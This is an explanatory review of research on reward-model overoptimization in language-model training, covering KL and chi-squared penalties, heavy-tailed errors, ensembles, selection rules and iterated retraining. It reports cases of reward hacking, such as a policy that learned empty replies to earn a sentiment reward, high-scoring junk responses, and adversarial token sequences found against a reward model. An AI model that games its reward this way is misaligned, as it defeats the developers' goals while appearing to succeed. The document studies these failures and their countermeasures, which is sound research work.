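Gao and colleagues tested whether a penalty gives better results than stopping earlier. They trained a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against a proxy reward model of the same size, using PPO with several penalty strengths, and plotted gold reward against the KL divergence from the reference policy. All the runs followed the same curve, so a policy trained with a strong penalty had the same gold reward as one trained with no penalty at the same KL divergence. The penalty only made the gold reward settle earlier, much as early stopping would.

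At a given KL divergence, policies trained with a penalty had higher proxy rewards but no higher gold rewards. The penalty seems to have discouraged changes that didn't raise the proxy reward. Because it widened the gap between the two rewards, a developer who could see only the proxy reward would have been more misled with the penalty than without it.

If this pattern holds generally, a penalty can't raise the peak of the gold reward and only determines where on the curve the run ends. In the earlier made-up example for reinforcement learning, gold reward peaks at 1.36 at a distance of 7.4 nats. A penalty that holds the policy at 2 nats gives 1.17, and one that lets it reach 20 nats gives 1.12. The developer has to choose β before the run, whereas early stopping lets them choose among saved checkpoints afterward. But a penalized run that has settled near the peak can continue without moving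 much further.

Gao and colleagues saw signs that this result could be especially sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training algorithm. They also couldn't explain why PPO's limit on each update, which indirectly slows the growth of KL, seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty. The sweep used one policy size, one reward model size and a simulated judge. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) relies on the same sweep to argue that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping at a KL threshold. It also expresses doubt that the proof by Korbak and colleagues covers early stopping, because that proof concerns a penalized run that has converged.

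### When rare errors are very large

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that even a strict limit on KL divergence can fail to limit the proxy reward when rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme rewards become rare more slowly than any exponential. In the paper, the proxy reward is the true value plus an error. With heavy-tailed rewards, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

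To see how, suppose the reference policy's chance of a score above t is 1/t². Now take a policy that produces such responses with probability 10/t and otherwise answers as before. Each of these responses scores more than t, so they add at least 10 points to the average reward, whatever t is. If q is the reference policy's chance of a score above t and p is the new policy's chance, the cost is

KL = p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

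| Threshold t | Reference policy's chance | New policy's chance | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1% | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.001% | 0.00015 |

The KL divergence shrinks because it averages the log of how much more likely each response has become, and the new policy gives these responses less often as t grows. With a Gaussian reward, a small KL divergence allows only a small gain. A divergence of K nats can raise the mean of a Gaussian reward by at most σ√(2K), which is 0.4 standard deviations for 0.08 nats and less than 0.02 for 0.00015 nats.

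The extra proxy reward brings almost no gain in true value. At t = 1,000, the policy still answers as before 99% of the time, so if true value lies within a fixed range, the average can change by only about 1% of that range. "Catastrophic" in the paper's title therefore means that optimization achieves nothing; responses need not get worse. The average could still fall substantially if the other 1% of responses were extremely harmful.

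Light-tailed errors lead to the opposite result if they are independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues prove that when true value and error are both light-tailed and true value has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true value grows without limit as β approaches zero. The formula for the optimum shows why. If the reward is V + X, with V the true value and X the error, then

e^((V + X)/β) = e^(V/β) · e^(X/β)

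When V and X are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of V. The optimal policy therefore has the same true value as a policy optimized for V alone with the same β, although the error increases its KL divergence. With heavy-tailed errors, the average of e^(X/β) is infinite for every β, so Z is infinite and no optimum exists.

Heavy tails make these useless policies possible, but training might not find one. A run that samples a few million responses would probably never produce a response with a one-in-a-trillion probability. Kwa and colleagues think a KL budget makes this failure more likely than a fixed penalty does. Once a policy has reached its budget and gets a very high reward from rare hacks, it can gain more reward by making those hacks more extreme than by improving its ordinary responses.

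A bounded reward prevents this failure. Rubric rewards between 0 and 1 can't have heavy tails, although policies have learned to hack them in other ways. A developer can also clip a reward model's scores to a fixed range, but this causes problems when the true value is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no reason to avoid enormous losses if they lowered its reward no more than moderate ones did.

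### The tails of two reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two real reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the OpenAssistant project and Starling 7B-alpha. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked approximately Gaussian for the smaller model on random tokens and for Starling on Llama's texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, because one plot had an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

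Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so the experiments also included a search for token sequences with high Starling scores, using a method designed to find inputs that break a model's safety training. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but Llama would almost never write it. A policy that used it 1% of the time would raise average reward by only 0.019, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. Selecting high-scoring ordinary texts would raise average reward far more for the same KL divergence.

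These measurements suggest, but don't establish, that the two reward models have light-tailed errors. The researchers could measure only total scores, and they argue that a light-tailed total makes light-tailed errors likely but not certain. A sample of 16,000 is also too small to reveal much about responses with a probability of one in a million, and the search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

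Light tails also don't make a reward model safe to optimize. In tests by Gui and colleagues, a Starling reward model of the same size was one of those that did worse than chance at selecting Python programs. If errors were light-tailed and independent of true value, the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured should not have occurred. Kwa and colleagues think it probably occurred because errors depend on quality, though they can't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails.

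Dependent errors can defeat a KL penalty even when every distribution is Gaussian. In the earlier best-of-n example, good and bad responses are equally common, but scores vary twice as much among the bad ones. Reweighting by e^(score/β) makes the odds of a good response

e^(1/β − 1.5/β²)

The share of good responses from the optimal policy peaks at 54%, when β = 3. It falls to 38% at β = 1 and to under 2% at β = 0.5. In this case, the best penalty is strong enough to allow very little learning.

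### When the reference policy is an imitation

A KL penalty is reassuring only if the reference policy behaves well. For a language model, the reference policy is usually an imitation of human writing, and a policy can stay close to it without staying close to the people it imitates. Suppose a company's staff never insult customers, but a model trained on their messages would do so once in 1,000 replies. A policy that insults customers at the same rate can have zero KL divergence from the model, but its divergence from the staff is infinite.

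Cohen, Bengio and colleagues show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that optimization can exploit this difference. They study an idealized Bayesian imitator, which considers every pattern of behaviour that a computer program could produce and gives shorter programs more weight. After a new kind of event, the imitator has no evidence about what people would do next, so it can't rule out that they would switch to a simple, unfamiliar behaviour, such as whatever maximizes the reward.

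Switching to a new behaviour adds little KL divergence if the behaviour is simple. If a program for it needs 30 more bits than a program for normal behaviour, the imitator gives it at least 2⁻³⁰ times as much weight. Switching then adds at most about 21 nats, however long the new behaviour lasts. More training data helps only by making unprecedented events more complex, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. They analyse Solomonoff induction, which can't be computed exactly, so their theorem doesn't apply directly to existing language models.

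Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, a language model that had learned only to predict text. A policy played a teacher in a conversation, and Mixtral was both the student and the reference policy. The reward was how positive a small sentiment classifier rated the student's replies. An ordinary fixed penalty didn't work because it became too small to matter once the policy found a strategy with a high enough reward, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the policy from learning at all. The researchers therefore designed a network that couldn't exceed a set KL budget for the whole conversation.

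With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. Empty replies from the student counted as neutral, so mutual silence gave a steady reward of 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few turns, because after several empty messages Mixtral itself predicted more of them, and staying silent added almost no further divergence. The policy also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the 256-token limit. With a budget of 10 nats, it was silent less consistently.

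When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it chose the unoptimized model over the 20-nat policy 89% of the time and over the 10-nat policy 85%. A budget of 10 nats lets a policy always do something that the reference policy does in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing, so the policy had probably moved further from human behaviour than its 10-nat budget suggests.

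In longer conversations with the same total KL budget, the 10-nat policy gave empty replies about as often as in shorter ones, and the 20-nat policy gave them more often. The lower KL per token did not bring the behaviour closer to normal. Even 20 nats spread over 256 tokens, less than 0.1 nats per token, was enough to change the whole conversation. Developers should therefore track total KL.

The reward in this experiment was crude, and a policy trained against a good reward model would have less to gain from silence. Silence was also a simple strategy for reasons particular to this reward, so the experiment doesn't test whether near-optimal strategies are simple in general. It does show how a policy can incur a KL penalty for starting an unlikely pattern but little more for continuing it, because the reference policy would continue it too.

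Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference policy, which would give each action the lowest probability that any well-supported model of human behaviour assigns to it. If the correct model is among them, no action gets more probability than people would give it, so a KL limit relative to this policy is at least as strict as one relative to the people themselves. The probabilities can sum to less than 1, and the system would ask a person for help with the remaining probability. Nobody yet knows how to approximate this policy efficiently.

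### Penalizing rare responses more heavily

A different remedy is to change how the penalty measures distance. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = the average, over responses y drawn from π, of π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1

KL averages the log of the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one, while chi-squared averages the ratio minus one. If a response becomes 1,000 times as likely, it counts as 6.9 in the KL average and 999 in the chi-squared average. In the heavy-tailed example, the KL divergence falls from 0.60 to 0.00015 as t rises from 100 to a million, but the chi-squared divergence stays at about 100.

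The heavier penalty gives a guarantee that KL can't. Laidlaw and colleagues assume only that proxy and true reward have a positive correlation ρ on the reference policy's own behaviour. With both rewards in units of their standard deviations under the reference policy, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)]

The proxy reward is ρ times the true reward plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward and has a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²). A policy can raise the average of any quantity by at most √χ² times that quantity's standard deviation. The remainder can therefore add at most √(1 − ρ²)·√χ² to the average proxy reward, and any gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

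Suppose the correlation ρ between proxy and true reward is 0.8, so that √(1 − ρ²) is 0.6. If a policy gains 1 standard deviation of proxy reward with a chi-squared divergence of 1, its true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8, or 0.5. If the same gain requires a divergence of 4, the bound is −0.25, so true reward could fall. The bound holds even when errors depend on quality, but it requires a finite variance, which rewards with the 1/t² tail narrowly lack. A developer also needs some measure of true reward to estimate the correlation.

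Laidlaw and colleagues tested both penalties on a language model, with a large reward model as the gold judge and a smaller one as the proxy. The table gives the median gold reward over five runs at the best penalty strength for each method:

| Training | Gold reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 16.37 | 0 |
| No penalty | 9.16 | 0.80 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 | 0.27 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 | 0.07 |

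Each penalty prevented a large loss. The comparison with no penalty doesn't show that a penalty does better than early stopping, since the unpenalized policy had trained well past its best point. Chi-squared scored only 0.13 higher than KL, less than the variation among the KL runs, so this is weak evidence that it does better on average. Its clearer advantages were that its runs varied less and it worked over a wider range of penalty strengths.

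In tasks with many steps, the choice of what to penalize can matter more than the choice of divergence. In the simulated insulin task that Pan and colleagues also used, giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changes each action, but the changes add up to dangerous glucose levels. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore also penalized differences from the reference policy in the states and actions reached over time, called the occupancy measure. The true reward, in thousands, was −72.6 for the reference policy and −599 without a penalty. It was −73.4 with a KL penalty on actions alone and −48.9 with a KL penalty on the occupancy measure. Using chi-squared instead of KL on the occupancy measure raised it only slightly further, to −47.6.

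Penalizing actions and penalizing the occupancy measure are equivalent when a chatbot writes a single response and then receives a score. They can differ when an agent uses tools or holds a long conversation, because a small change in one action affects everything that follows.

### Reasoning models trained without a penalty

Many recent recipes for training reasoning models have no KL penalty, but their rewards usually come from a program that checks the answer. *DAPO* (2025), a widely copied recipe, has no KL term in its objective, though it still limits each update. It classifies answers by whether they are equivalent to a known correct one. *UloRL* (2025), a method for training models to write very long outputs, follows DAPO in removing the KL term. The main experiments in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) also have no KL penalty, and the reward is 1 for a correct final answer, −1 for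 a wrong one and −2 for a response with no answer in the required format.

Some reasoning work still uses the penalty. GRPO as used for DeepSeek-R1, a prominent reasoning model, includes one, according to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Opponents consider the penalty too conservative for long chains of reasoning, since it discourages a policy from exploring solutions that the reference policy would rarely write. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) cites memory savings as another argument for dropping it. Computing the penalty requires the reference policy's probabilities as well as the current policy's.

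Removing the KL penalty is less risky when a program checks the final answer, because the program applies the same test however far the response is from the reference policy. The program can still make mistakes, such as rejecting a correct answer in an unexpected format, but it has no learned preferences for the policy to exploit.

A KL penalty is still useful when the check is perfect. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0, every policy that is always right earns the same reward, whether it keeps many ways of solving a problem or only one. As β approaches zero, the penalized optimum approaches the reference policy restricted to its correct answers, which preserves their relative frequencies. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* treats this policy as the real target of training. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is small, for example log 10, or 2.3 nats, if the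 reference policy is right 10% of the time.

In tests with the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) found that removing the KL penalty changed scores relatively little. Some of those runs combined the checked reward with a second signal that isn't directly linked to accuracy. The penalty seems to matter more when no program checks the answer. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) rewards a policy for measures of its own certainty, which can rise without the code improving. A KL penalty of 0.005 moderately reduced the resulting collapse in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) trains on tasks without checkable answers, where a stronger KL term helped keep the policy's written reasoning from shrinking to almost nothing.

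None of these experiments removes the penalty when training against a learned model of human preferences, so the success of recipes like DAPO doesn't show that such training works without it. But the penalty also limits what the policy can learn, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control a "last-resort hedge" because it confines the policy to a smaller region, where the policy still maximizes the same flawed reward. The paper argues for correcting the reward itself.

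## Other countermeasures and their measured gains

Besides penalizing KL divergence, developers can change the score, choose among responses more cautiously, or retrain the reward model as the policy changes. Some countermeasures only delay the peak in gold reward or reduce the drop after it, while others raise the peak. A developer who already measures gold reward and stops optimizing at the peak gains little from a delay alone.

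### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained separately, for example on different random samples of the comparisons. It is meant to reduce errors that only one model makes. If one model gives a strange response a high score by accident, the others will probably score it lower.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al.) introduced three ways to combine the scores from an ensemble of reward models. Mean scoring averages them, and worst-case scoring takes the lowest. Variance-penalized scoring takes the average and subtracts λ times the variance between members, so disagreement lowers the score.

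Suppose all ten members of an ensemble give an ordinary response 2 points. Eight of them give a suspicious response 3 points, and the other two give it −1. Mean scoring ranks the suspicious response higher, by 2.2 to 2. The suspicious response gets −1 under worst-case scoring and 0.9 under variance-penalized scoring with λ = 0.5. The ordinary response still gets 2 under both, so it ranks higher.

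*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives all three rules from a single formula. It imagines an adversary who can shift a response's possible rewards downwards, at a cost of β times the KL divergence from the original distribution. The response's score is then

−β · log E[e^(−r/β)]

where E is the average over the members. A large β makes the adversary weak, and the formula approaches the mean. As β approaches zero, it approaches the lowest score. If the possible rewards are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², it equals μ − σ²/(2β), which is variance-penalized scoring with λ = 1/(2β).

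For an ensemble that splits eight to two, the normal formula is only an approximation. The suspicious response gets these scores:

| β | Exact formula | μ − σ²/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.06 | 2.07 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | −0.20 | −0.36 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −10.6 |

At β = 0.1, variance-penalized scoring gives the response a score far below the lowest that any member gave it. A penalty this strong would also reject good responses on which the members moderately disagree. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test which rule works best in training.

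Pessimism lowers a response's score when reward estimates disagree. This doesn't follow from Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian interpretation, which treats the reward as evidence about a response. Averaging that evidence over an uncertain reward r gives a score of β · log E[e^(r/β)], which is never below the mean reward, so disagreement raises the score. Pessimism is a deliberate safeguard against a policy that exploits errors in the reward.

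### Errors that every member shares

None of these rules can remove an error that all the ensemble members share, such as one learned from the labelers' biases. If every member overrates long answers by the same amount, that error adds no variance to penalize.

In the Gaussian model, if true value and error both have a variance of 1, half of any gain in one reward model's score is real. Averaging five reward models with independent errors cuts the error variance to 0.2 and raises the share that is real to 83%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models cuts the variance only to 0.6, and the share is 63%. At that correlation, adding more models can't raise the share above 67%.

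Experiments are consistent with this. According to *A Unifying Lens*, Coste and colleagues found that the pessimistic rules reduced reward hacking. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles also reduce hacking under best-of-n and PPO, but don't eliminate it because their members can fail in the same way. One alternative is to send responses on which the members disagree to a stronger judge. The judge adds information that the ensemble lacks, but this method works only when the members disagree.

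### Softer selection among n responses

Soft best-of-n picks one of the n responses at random instead of always returning the highest-scoring one. The probability of picking a response with score r is proportional to e^(c·r), where the constant c sets how strongly the rule favours high scores. At c = 0 every response is equally likely, and as c grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n.

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, analyse this rule with scores rescaled to be evenly spread between 0 and 1. They prove that its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most

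log [n / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−c))]

This limit never exceeds c, however large n becomes, whereas the divergence of ordinary best-of-n can keep growing. Soft best-of-n requires no training, and as n grows it approaches the optimal solution to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength 1/c.

Consider again the reward model that ranks responses well except for the top 1%, which is high-scoring junk. Ordinary best-of-n peaked at a true value of 0.83 with 11 draws and fell to 0.20 with 1,000. With a very large number of draws, soft best-of-n gives these results:

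| c | Responses from the top 1% | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 0.77 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.82 |
| 20 | 18% | 0.81 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.49 |

The best setting of c reaches about 0.83, the same as best-of-11. Softening prevents extra draws from doing harm, but in this example it needs far more draws to reach the same peak. A poor choice of c is as harmful as a poor choice of n.

Khalaf and colleagues address that choice in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025). They derive conditions under which selecting harder on an imperfect reward must eventually lower true value. Their HedgeTune method looks for the best setting of the selection rule, and in their experiments hedging significantly outperformed ordinary best-of-n with little extra computation. The best-of-n identity implies that finding this setting requires knowing how true value varies with proxy rank,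 so a developer has to measure some true values first. Gui and colleagues likewise needed checked answers to choose their cap on n.

Best-of-Poisson picks the number of responses to sample from a Poisson distribution, then keeps the response with the highest reward. When rewards are evenly spread, this comes very close to the ideal KL-penalized policy.

### A chi-squared rule for selection

Audrey Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) propose a more cautious rule in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, using the chi-squared divergence that Laidlaw and colleagues recommend for training. The rule seeks the policy that maximizes the average proxy reward minus (s/2)·χ², where s sets the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives

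π(y) = π_ref(y) · max(0, r(y) − λ) / s

The threshold λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The system draws n responses from the reference policy, uses their scores to estimate λ, and accepts a response with a probability proportional to how far it scores above λ. A response's weight grows only linearly with its score, whereas under a KL penalty it would grow exponentially.

The difference is large in the earlier example, where the reference policy gives an ordinary answer (score 0) 90% of the time, a better one (score 1) 9% of the time, and a worthless trick (score 3) 1% of the time.

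| Selection rule | Ordinary | Better | Trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-25 | 7% | 71% | 22% |
| Best-of-500 | 0% | under 1% | over 99% |
| Chi-squared, s = 0.5 | 68% | 25% | 7% |
| Chi-squared, s = 0.12 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| Chi-squared, s = 0.06 | 0% | 60% | 40% |

In this example, the probability of the better answer never exceeds 20% with a KL penalty, but it reaches 75% with the chi-squared rule and stays there as more responses are drawn. Best-of-25 does almost as well, so the rule's main advantage over best-of-n is that drawing many responses is safe.

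The rule's guarantee depends on coverage, meaning how often the reference policy already writes the responses that a good policy would choose. Aminian and colleagues use a similar measure, which for a policy π is

C = the average, over responses y drawn from π, of π(y)/π_ref(y)

C equals 1 + χ², where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of a policy from the reference policy. A policy that keeps only one in 25 of the reference policy's responses has C = 25. If the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses is ε, its average error on another policy's responses is at most ε√C. For best-of-n, C is n²/(2n − 1), or roughly n/2, so this limit grows with √n. When scores run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, the limit is 0.28 at n = 64. At n = 1,000 it is 1.1, which is more than the largest possible error and so guarantees nothing.

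The chi-squared term penalizes exactly this growth. With s = ε/√C, where C is the coverage of some target policy, the true reward of the ideal version of the rule is at most 2ε√C below the target's. For C = 25 and ε = 0.01, the gap is at most 0.1. The guarantee is weak if good responses are very rare, because C is then large.

In practice, the rule seems to be safe but conservative. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, report that its performance held up as n grew, but that it struggled to beat best-of-n with a well-chosen n for most policies and reward models. They attribute this to a penalty that applies equally to all unusual responses, whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge them. Block worked on both the rule and the method in this paper.

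### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

Yu and colleagues lower the scores only of responses that appear to differ from the reward model's training data. Their method, called caution, reverses a reinforcement learning technique that rewards an agent for reaching situations it can't predict.

The policy first answers a set of training prompts. A small network, the predictor, then learns to reproduce the reward model's activations at one layer for those answers. Its error should be small on familiar responses and large on unusual ones. To select from n new responses, the system rescales the reward scores and the prediction errors, subtracts a multiple of the error from each score, and picks the response with the highest result. Training the predictor requires prompts but no human labels.

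In the experiments, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote up to 512 responses per problem, and a reward model from the OpenAssistant project scored them. The predictor was trained only on GSM8K. The tests also used two harder sets, MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of other reasoning tasks).

| Problems | Selected by | Best accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Reward | 79.3% | 71.5% |
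| GSM8K | Reward with penalty | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| GSM8K | Familiarity alone | 81.3% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | Reward | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| MATH-500 | Reward with penalty | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| MATH-500 | Familiarity alone | 13.6% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Reward | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Reward with penalty | 18.5% | 11.0% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Familiarity alone | 22.9% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised peak accuracy by 3.3 percentage points and accuracy at n = 512 by 9.6 points. Yu and colleagues report gains of 4.2% and 15.5%, but these are relative increases, and the 15.5% figure compares peak accuracy with the penalty to accuracy at n = 512 without it. They also call the improvement monotonic, although accuracy with the penalty fell 1.5 points from its peak.

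Choosing answers by familiarity alone beat the reward model on all three sets of problems. Adding the reward to familiarity raised the peak on GSM8K by only 1.3 points, so most of the benefit there came from choosing typical answers. On the two harder sets, it made the results worse.

Part of the gain may come from formatting. One wrong answer, which ignored the required format, ranked first out of 1,000 by reward alone and 996th with the penalty. Yu and colleagues suggest that the penalty favours answers in the familiar format. The 1.7% accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard is so low that many selected answers may have failed because of their format.

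Accuracy at n = 512 was 81.0% when the predictor learned to match the reward model, but at most 74.9% in the same test when it learned to match a randomly initialized network. The most accurate predictors had about half the error of the simpler ones, but gave a lower peak accuracy (around 80%, compared with about 82%) because they could also reproduce the activations for unusual responses.

The method can't correct errors on familiar responses. If a policy often writes confident but wrong answers and the reward model overrates them, the predictor learns to treat them as normal.

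### Predicted gains from retraining

To keep the reward model accurate as the policy changes, developers can have people compare the policy's latest responses, train a new reward model on those comparisons, and resume optimization. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to predict how much this would help.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, as before, and suppose that k rounds of training each cover a distance of d/k. Each round then adds

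(d/k) · (α − β log(d/k))

to the gold reward. Since log(d/k) = log d − log k, the total over k rounds is

R(d) = d · (α − β log d + β log k)

The gain over a single round is therefore β·d·log k. Retraining offsets the losses in the β term but doesn't change the α term, which includes the effect of ordinary noise.

In the earlier made-up example with α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold reward from a single round peaks at 1.36, at a distance of 2.7. Four rounds covering the same total distance would give a gold reward of 3.24. Continuing training to the new peak would multiply both the peak distance and the peak gold reward by the number of rounds, so four rounds would reach a gold reward of 5.4 at 118 nats.

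This prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, so that each new reward model is as useful as the first and the improved policy has as much left to gain. It also assumes that distances add up, so that four rounds of 1 unit move the policy 4 units. Gao and colleagues didn't test either assumption, and they warn that the formula must fail when k is large enough. Because the formula has an unrealistic infinite slope at the origin, it predicts that the gain at a fixed total distance grows without limit as the rounds become shorter.

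### Four rounds of retraining

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied four rounds of RLHF. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model chose the better response in each pair. The researchers trained a new proxy reward model on these choices and optimized a 410-million-parameter policy against it for 6,000 steps of PPO, with a very small KL penalty. They ran most settings eight times.

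After one round, gold reward collapsed to negative values beyond about 200 nats. When every round restarted from the original policy, gold reward in the fourth round stayed positive at similar distances. The best method trained each new proxy on the comparisons from all rounds so far. It clearly outperformed the others between 50 and 200 nats, but its gains levelled off after three rounds and some overoptimization remained.

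Some of this improvement comes from more data, since the fourth proxy had four times as many comparisons as the first. But proxies trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first, so fresh responses helped even without a larger dataset.

Developers can combine the reward models from successive rounds instead of pooling the comparisons. Averaging the models' scores gave no significant gain over using the latest reward model. When the proxy reward models had 160 million parameters instead of 70 million, both averaging and worst-case scoring improved substantially and performed nearly as well as pooling the comparisons.

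Continuing each round from the previous round's final policy, the setup closest to Gao and colleagues' assumptions, did worst. The policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Its responses had become less varied, which left later rounds little room to improve. Starting each round partway between the previous round's starting and final policies led to steady improvement on average, but the most overoptimized runs did not recover.

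Wolf and colleagues didn't test the formula directly. It applies when a developer divides a given distance into short rounds, but their rounds were long enough to go past the peak. Shorter rounds that stop before the peak might recover more of the predicted gain. However, the successful runs restarted each time, so their improvement came from better reward models rather than from adding up distances.

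### Giving the reward model the policy's internal states

Collecting comparisons in every round is slow and expensive. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes R2M, a cheaper way to adapt the reward model. The reward model normally receives only the text of a response. R2M also gives it the policy's hidden states, which are the policy's internal activations as it processes the response. A small added module combines these with the reward model's representation, and the influence of the hidden states grows during training.

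After each policy update, R2M takes the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt and trains the reward model to prefer the higher-scoring one. A second term in the loss widens the differences between scores. R2M updates only the added module and the final scoring layer, which keeps the computation low.

On a test set of preferences, the reward model's accuracy rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy and to 78.6% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy. The policies also improved. These are their win rates on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic benchmark for chat responses, after correcting for length:

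| Training with GRPO | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward model | 22.7% | 29.5% |
| Updating only the scoring layer | 23.5% | 32.0% |
| R2M | 25.8% | 35.6% |

In tests with a different training algorithm, replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered the Llama policy's win rate from 34.5% to 25.4%, so the states seem to carry useful information. Adding the states without training the new module also did worse than a fixed reward model.

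R2M has no outside source of correction during training, so if the reward model already gives an exploitative response the highest score, the next update reinforces that ranking. The higher test accuracy suggests this usually didn't happen. But that test used existing responses, and the policy results come from the end of training, so they don't show whether R2M delayed a peak in quality or raised it. R2M also moved the policy further from the reference policy, which could cause problems in a longer run.

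### Starting from a more conservative policy

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that another possible countermeasure, keeping the policy close to its reference during an initial stage of training on fixed comparisons, made later hacking worse. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with DPO at three strengths of KL penalty, then optimized each version against the average score of three small reward models and measured its accuracy on GSM8K.

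Their measure of hacking divides the proxy reward and the accuracy by their starting values, subtracts the accuracy ratio from the reward ratio, and adds up the positive differences over the run. The total was 31.1 at the weakest penalty, 43.0 at the middle one and 145.8 at the strongest.

This is weak evidence. Three results would fall in this order by chance one time in six, and the paper reports no variation between runs. The second stage also had its own KL penalty, set in proportion to the first, so the experiment changed two things at once.

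The least conservative policy may have looked safest only because of how the measure is calculated. The difference between the ratios was negative for most of training, and with the weakest penalty it fell as low as −3 million. A value that low could occur if the policy got no answers right at the first check, because the formula would then divide by a tiny constant. Any later correct answer would produce a huge negative difference, which the total counts as zero.

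The proposed explanation also doesn't fit the results well. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a strong penalty makes responses less varied and moves them away from the reward models' training data. But variety was almost the same in all three policies, and the most conservative one wrote responses closest to that data. Sahoo and colleagues also prove in their appendix that variety increases with the penalty, the opposite of their claim. Disagreement among the reward models did rise slightly, from 1.80 to 2.09.

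*Learning a Pessimistic Reward in RLHF* reports that fine-tuning the reward model to be pessimistic prevents reward hacking even without a KL penalty. This doesn't contradict Sahoo and colleagues' result, which concerns a cautious starting policy rather than a cautious reward.

### Costs and effects on the peak

The cheapest methods tend to delay or flatten the decline, while those that raised the peak used additional information.

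| Method | Main extra cost | Measured or expected effect on the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | One more scoring pass per member | Can raise it if members' errors differ |
| Soft or chi-squared selection | Some true values to choose the setting | Similar height, but a large n does less harm |
| Penalty for unfamiliar responses | A small predictor and roughly one more scoring pass | 3.3 points higher on GSM8K |
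| Retraining on fresh responses | New comparisons and a new training run each round | Higher for about three rounds, then level |
| R2M | A small module updated at every step | Not measured, though final results improved |

Rubric dropout also adds almost no overhead and mainly slows the decline. Soft and chi-squared selection use the same scores as best-of-n, so they can't separate a good response from a bad one with the same score. The predictor in caution sometimes can, because it measures how typical a response is. Among these methods, only fresh comparisons add new human judgement, and they are the most expensive.

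Selection methods require n responses to every question for as long as the system is in use, while developers pay for retraining once per round. With enough users, a selection method that costs little per response can therefore become more expensive than collecting another round of comparisons.

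## What developers report from deployed systems

Developers of public chatbots combine several rewards and test each new version before release, precautions that most of the experiments described so far lacked. Their documents show that reward signals still fail despite these precautions, and that some developers have changed how they train models because of the risk. But a new release usually changes the data, the model and the reward together, so these documents can't show how a failure depends on optimization pressure alone.

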